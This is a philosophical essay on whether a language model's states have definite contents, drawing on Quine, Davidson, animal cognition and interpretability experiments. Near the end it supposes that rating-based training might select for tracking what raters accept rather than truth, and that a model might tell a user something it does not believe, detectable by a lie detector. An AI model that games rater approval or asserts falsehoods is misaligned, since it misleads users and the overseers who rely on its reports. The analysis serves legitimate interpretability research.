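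Gurnee and Tegmark's probes read the positions of places from a language model's activations, so someone might log that the model represents Paris as north of Rome. Someone else could write a rival log in which each of these states is about the place's antipode, the point on the opposite side of the earth. The state for Paris would then be about a patch of the Pacific south-east of New Zealand.

Let *f(a)* be the antipode of *a*, and let *N(a, b)* mean that *a* is north of *b*. The rival log replaces *N* with a relation *N\**, which holds between two places when *N* holds between their antipodes. The antipode of an antipode is the original place, so

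$$N^*(f(a),f(b)) \leftrightarrow N(a,b)$$

Whenever the model is right about Paris and Rome under the first log's attributions, it is right about their antipodes, two patches of ocean, under the rival log's. Distances don't distinguish the logs either, because the antipodes of two cities are exactly as far apart as the cities. Davidson gave a similar example in which names refer to the shadows of things.

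*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, uses this tradition to challenge thought logs. It argues that incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. If so, an AI agent may have no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record, and the log's contents will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that to keep propositional interpretability, we must either give up interpretivism or find strict constraints, for instance of ideal rationality, that select one set of attitudes.

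Rationality alone doesn't seem strict enough to decide between the contents that fit. The antipodal log preserves every logical relation in the original, so a model whose beliefs are perfectly consistent when read as being about cities is just as consistent when they are read as being about patches of ocean.

It is less clear how serious a problem this is. Davidson thought indeterminacy was as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The antipodal log may likewise describe the same facts on a different scale for places. The argument in the abstract requires logs that remain incompatible after we allow for such differences of scale.

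Chalmers can also use evidence that Quine and Davidson did not allow. He grants that theories based only on how a system uses its states "often leave many indeterminacies". Information about what causes a state can remove some of these, though he thinks it works better for perception than for abstract concepts such as democracy. The facts about a system's computation may also be too few to settle what it represents. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Two identical networks, one trained on texts from Earth and the other on texts from that planet, might represent different liquids. There is no indeterminacy in this case, because knowing which planet the texts came from would settle which liquid a network represents. Alternatively, as Chalmers suggests, the interpreter could write "the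 clear liquid around here" in the log.

### A dog under the wrong tree

Philosophers have had the same argument about animals. In the early 1970s, Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought we could properly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

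In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson asked what exactly the dog believes. The oak might also be the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. It would be strange to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, but it isn't obvious why "the oak" is any better. Davidson argued that to have a belief about a tree as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water. Nothing the dog does seems to show that it has them. He concluded, partly on other grounds, that creatures without language have no beliefs.

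Stephen Stich raised a similar doubt in 1979 about a dog and its bone. The dog knows nothing about skeletons and might treat a realistic plastic bone as the real thing, so it hardly seems to have our concept of a bone. Stich accepted that dogs have internal states that interact much as our beliefs and desires do, but he doubted that any that-clause in our language states their content.

The examples show that no English sentence fits the dog's state perfectly, but this isn't enough to establish Davidson's conclusion. The dog barks at the oak and ignores the maple, so its state has something to do with that particular tree. Barking at the oak is a mistake, and it would be odd if nothing in the dog were mistaken.

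### Can a thought have a format that no sentence matches?

In *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, Beck (2019) traces the difficulty to the format of animals' thoughts. His example is Sarah, a chimpanzee who chose pictures or objects to complete a sequence of actions. She chose a stick when a person was struggling to reach bananas and a key when a person was stuck in a cage. The experimenters concluded that she had concepts of intention, belief and knowledge, but other researchers doubted that these human concepts captured her perspective. Teaching her a simple language didn't help, because people then had to work out what her words meant.

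Beck's argument starts from Quine's linguist, who can make progress because words recur across sentences. If the speakers accept "Schnee ist weiss" and "Schnee ist kalt", reject "Schnee ist rot", and say "Schnee!" only when there is snow around, she can make a good guess at what "Schnee" means. Beck infers that we can translate sentences largely because we can translate their words. He then claims that animals' thoughts have parts too, but that these parts don't match our words and fit together in a completely different way. If so, none of our sentences translates such a thought exactly.

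Sarah's thought may have a definite content, so this is not Quine's indeterminacy. The Mona Lisa likewise has one particular smile, although, as Beck says, "smirking slyly" fits many. A list of the colour at every point on the canvas would let someone reproduce the painting, but the list would be about colours, not about a woman. Beck doesn't mean that animals think in pictures, only that they don't think in anything like human sentences.

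Beck's argument is the best case for a link between the format of a state and what anyone can report of its content. The argument is clearer with numbers than with smiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that he has also argued from pigeons' ability to compare quantities. Suppose a pigeon can tell two numbers of pecks apart only if the larger is at least a quarter more than the smaller. It can represent 40 as fewer than 50, and 48 as fewer than 60, but not 48 as fewer than 50. A bird with a separate symbol for each number could combine its symbols for 48 and 50 to represent that comparison too. The pigeon's state is more like the level of liquid in an unmarked glass. "It has pecked 40 times" is too precise to report such a state, and "It has pecked about 40 times" doesn't specify how far off the number can be.

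However, one can describe a content exactly without copying its parts. A dot on a map contains no words, but the sentence "The tower is at 48.858 degrees north and 2.294 degrees east" states where the dot puts the tower, and more digits can be added for greater precision. The sentence is also about the tower, so Beck's objection to the list of colours doesn't apply. For the pigeon, a researcher could draw a curve showing how readily the bird treats each number as the number of pecks. Crelier (2020) relies on Dennett's distinction between expressing a thought and describing it to argue that language can express animals' thoughts. A description like the curve may capture everything the pigeon's state represents, even if nobody who reads it thinks as the pigeon does.

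An unfamiliar format is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a thought to be one we can't report. A system might think in inner sentences, one of which applies a predicate "Q" to a molecule, where Q is a property that chemists have never noticed. We couldn't say what it believes, even though its format is just like ours. Conversely, a creature with a mental map may represent the church as north of the school, and our sentence "The church is north of the school" captures that part of the map without loss.

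There is still a weaker link between format and content. In *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, Beck (2023) distinguishes analogue contents from analogue vehicles and argues that when we perceive magnitudes, the vehicles help explain why the contents are analogue. This is plausible for the pigeon, because a state that varies smoothly and a little unreliably can hardly represent exactly 48 pecks. If so, format limits how closely a sentence can match the state. But Beck says that approximations are possible, and most reports about people are approximate too. For example, "Galileo believed that the earth moves" leaves out how fast he thought it moved.

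Beck's premise is also less likely to hold for language models, which learn from human sentences. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the markers that tie people to countries without changing the countries, so at least some of a model's states seem to have parts that match words. The position signals that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in long lists are more like the pigeon's pecks, and the best report of one might be "somewhere around the eleventh pair".

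### Eighty-five circuits

Unlike Quine's linguist, who could only listen and ask questions, interpretability researchers can inspect and change every number in a network. One might therefore expect them to find a single correct explanation of what the network does.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search completely. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested the network's circuits, or sub-networks, and found 85 that still gave every answer correctly on their own. For each neuron in a circuit, they then looked for logical operations, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations of this kind.

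They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for neurons that could be carrying out the steps of each. They tested each match by swapping activations between runs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different matches to neurons in total.

One set of activations can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If everything above 0.25 counts as "true", the neuron computes "or". If the cut-off is 0.75, it computes "and". Neither interpretation is wrong, but the neuron is really counting how many inputs are 1. The two interpretations compete only because the candidates were limited to logical operations. Some apparent indeterminacy may therefore come from a poorly chosen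 set of candidate interpretations.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four operations. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 working circuits.

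The experiments by Méloux and colleagues show that the usual criteria don't select one explanation, but there may still be a fact to find. A hospital may have three generators, each of which could keep the lights on by itself. It would be a mistake to ask which one is really the hospital's power supply, but an engineer can measure how much current each provides. Similarly, an intact network may use several of the 85 circuits together, and that would be a definite fact about it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They acknowledge that their networks are toys, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why it would.

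*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a more basic problem with tests that match an algorithm to a network. Such a test needs a map from the network's activations to the steps of the algorithm. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, passing the test is no evidence that the network runs the algorithm. With non-linear maps, over 80 per cent of swaps came out as the algorithm predicted even in untrained networks with random weights. The match must have come mostly from the maps. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but misses anything a network encodes non-linearly.

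Mallory's distinction between medium and format suggests a principled way to limit the maps. A map shouldn't rely on differences between activations that no later part of the network responds to, because those differences belong only to the medium. With this limit, a state's format helps determine its content.

The features that sparse autoencoders find in a model aren't unique either. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one test on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units in each autoencoder, only 30 per cent of the features were the same. An older type of autoencoder learned more consistent features than the current best type. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible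 features.

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Different divisions needn't conflict. The activation (3, 4) is three units of (1, 0) plus four units of (0, 1), and it is also five units of (0.6, 0.8). Similarly, one autoencoder might have a single feature for bridges where another has separate features for suspension bridges and other bridges. For belief, the important question is whether two autoencoders ever support contradictory entries in a log, and counting the features they share doesn't answer it.

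### What training selected a state to do

A state's history can help rule out candidate contents. Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a state's content depends on the relations to the world that explain how the system performs its functions. Those functions may come from evolution or from learning that kept whatever worked. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this kind of theory to language models. They think a model's states can be about the world, and not only about words, if training selected those states for carrying information about it.

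This rules out the patch of ocean. People wrote the model's training text about Paris because of things that happened in Paris. The model's state for Paris helps it predict that text because the text depends on the city, and the explanation doesn't involve the Pacific.

The functional view also allows for error. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small pellets. On this view, evolution kept the internal state behind the snap because it got frogs fed, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. If the state instead meant whatever sets it off, its content would include pellets and the frog could never be wrong. On the functional view, Malcolm's dog can also be wrong about the oak, and an edited model can be wrong about the Eiffel Tower.

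The frog example also shows that the same history can fit several contents. What the frog's ancestors caught was at once a fly, food for frogs, and a small, dark, moving thing. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both accept this history, but their theories differ on the content. Millikan's favours "food", because food is what did the frogs good. Neander's favours something like "small, dark and moving", because that is what a frog's eyes can detect.

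A similar problem arises when people rate a model's answers. Suppose that in 10,000 ratings, the raters reject a true answer or accept a false one 200 times. A state that tracks what is true would lead to a good rating 9,800 times, while one that tracks what raters accept would do so every time. Even if the raters were trying to reward truth, training may have selected for a state that tracks what they accept. Where the model can't distinguish truth from what raters accept, its training history may not determine which one the state represents.

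Assuming that the dog is rational rules out other candidate contents. Its chase would make no sense if it believed the cat was on the moon and wanted to make a noise at oaks, even though this belief and desire could explain its barking. David Lewis added that some contents are more natural than others, because they concern properties that mark real similarities between things. "North of" is more natural than "has an antipode that is north of the antipode of", so an interpreter should prefer it when both fit the evidence equally well.

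"Natural" has to mean more than "easy for us to express", or interpreters will keep finding their own concepts in other creatures. The property Q might mark a real similarity between molecules even though no chemist has a word for it. Also, "cat" and "animal" both seem natural enough, so we can't use Lewis's rule to decide which belongs in the report about the dog.

### What a true report requires

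Suppose we have ruled out the maple, the moon and the antipode of the oak. Three candidate contents might remain for the dog's state: "The cat went up the oak", "The animal I was chasing went up that tree" and "The thing I was chasing went up that tall thing". If nothing further favours one over the others, is Malcolm's report true?

One answer comes from the study of vague words such as "bald". Let *C* be the set of remaining candidates. Then

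$$R \text{ is true} \leftrightarrow \text{for every } c \text{ in } C,\ R \text{ would be true if the state had content } c$$

Likewise, *R* is false if it would be false on every candidate. If it would be true on some candidates and false on others, it is neither true nor false. On this account, "The dog believes that the cat went up the maple" is false. "The dog believes that the cat went up the oak" is true only if all three candidates match it well enough. They probably do by the standards of a conversation in the park, but by Davidson's standards only "The cat went up the oak" does, so the report is neither true nor false. The account therefore keeps many everyday reports true, but their truth depends on how close a match the reporter needs. Oddly, if the standard is strict, "Either the dog thinks it's a cat or it doesn't" is true even though neither half is true by itself.

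Another answer is to make the report relative to a contrast. "The dog believes that the cat went up the oak rather than the maple" is true if every remaining candidate matches "the oak" better than "the maple". That report is clearly true, but "the oak rather than the oldest tree in sight" is not, since the dog doesn't distinguish the two. "A cat rather than a squirrel" depends on whether the dog treats cats and squirrels differently. The approach suits interpretability because a good experiment tests one content against a specific alternative, as Nanda and colleagues did with "mine" and "black" in Othello-GPT. But the log entry has to include the contrast, because someone who reads only "The model believes that the disc is mine" may think the experiment ruled out alternatives that nobody tested.

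Ray Buchanan's *Is Belief a Propositional Attitude?* (2012) suggests a third answer by arguing that some belief reports are true even though neither the that-clause nor the speaker can plausibly be referring to any proposition. Hodgson's *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions* (2018) describes the example behind Buchanan's earlier version of the argument. Before a party, Tim asks Chet whether they are ready, and Chet says, "Every beer is in the bucket." He might mean every beer they bought at the shop or every beer in the flat, and the bucket in the backyard or the one filled with ice. Tim understands Chet if he thinks of any one of these. Since Tim doesn't have to grasp a particular proposition to understand him, Buchanan concludes that Chet didn't mean a particular one.

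In the earlier version of Buchanan's account, the that-clause in "Chet believes that every beer is in the bucket" picks out a type of proposition, and the report is true if Chet believes some proposition of that type. Hodgson replies that Chet means all the propositions, and that the reporter says of each one that Chet believes it. Suppose Chet knows that the beer is in the backyard but has forgotten that the bucket has ice in it. The report is then simply true on Buchanan's account, but on Hodgson's the reporter has said several things, some true and some false.

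Either account allows for a reporter who doesn't care whether the dog's state is about a cat or an animal. On Buchanan's account, Malcolm's report is true if the dog believes something of the right type. But in this earlier version Buchanan agrees with Hodgson that people believe full propositions, so Chet's words are less specific than what he believes. The dog's case is the reverse if its state is itself indeterminate. *Is Belief a Propositional Attitude?* might suit the dog better, because it suggests that belief can relate a believer to something other than a proposition. Hodgson also mentions Delia Belleri's view that some thoughts are as incomplete as the sentences we use to report them, which would help here.

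Buchanan and Grzankowski (2019), in *Propositions as Objects of the Attitudes*, add that propositions in a theory of mind mainly serve to keep track of how a state represents things, and that many kinds of entity could serve this purpose. On this view, we don't need to find the one true object of the dog's belief. This doesn't settle whether the dog represents a cat or merely an animal, because that depends on the dog, not on what we use to keep track of its belief.

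Suppose a language model reads "Greg lives in Italy", answers questions about the passage, and never does anything else, so that nothing in its training or behaviour favours any one of the three contents below.

| Report | If the content is "Greg lives in Italy" | If it is "The passage says that Greg lives in Italy" | If it is "'Italy' is the right answer about Greg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes that Greg lives in Italy | True | False | False |
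| The model believes that Greg lives in Peru | False | False | False |

If truth requires agreement between all the candidates, the report about Italy is neither true nor false, at least by the strict standard in the table. It is true relative to the contrast with Peru, but not relative to "The passage says so". On Buchanan's earlier account, it is true if "that Greg lives in Italy" picks out a type broad enough to include all three contents. Truth in this sense may be good enough for predicting the model's answers, but the report would mislead someone who planned to let the model address Greg's post. If the passage came from a novel, only a model that distinguished the story from the facts would avoid sending anything. Giving the model this task would also produce new evidence about which content its state has, and training it for the task might make one content correct where none was before.

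The report about Peru is false under every candidate content. If the model tells a user that Greg lives in Peru, and it has no other state that represents him as living there, it has said something it doesn't believe. A lie detector could be right about this even if nobody can say exactly what the model believes about Greg.
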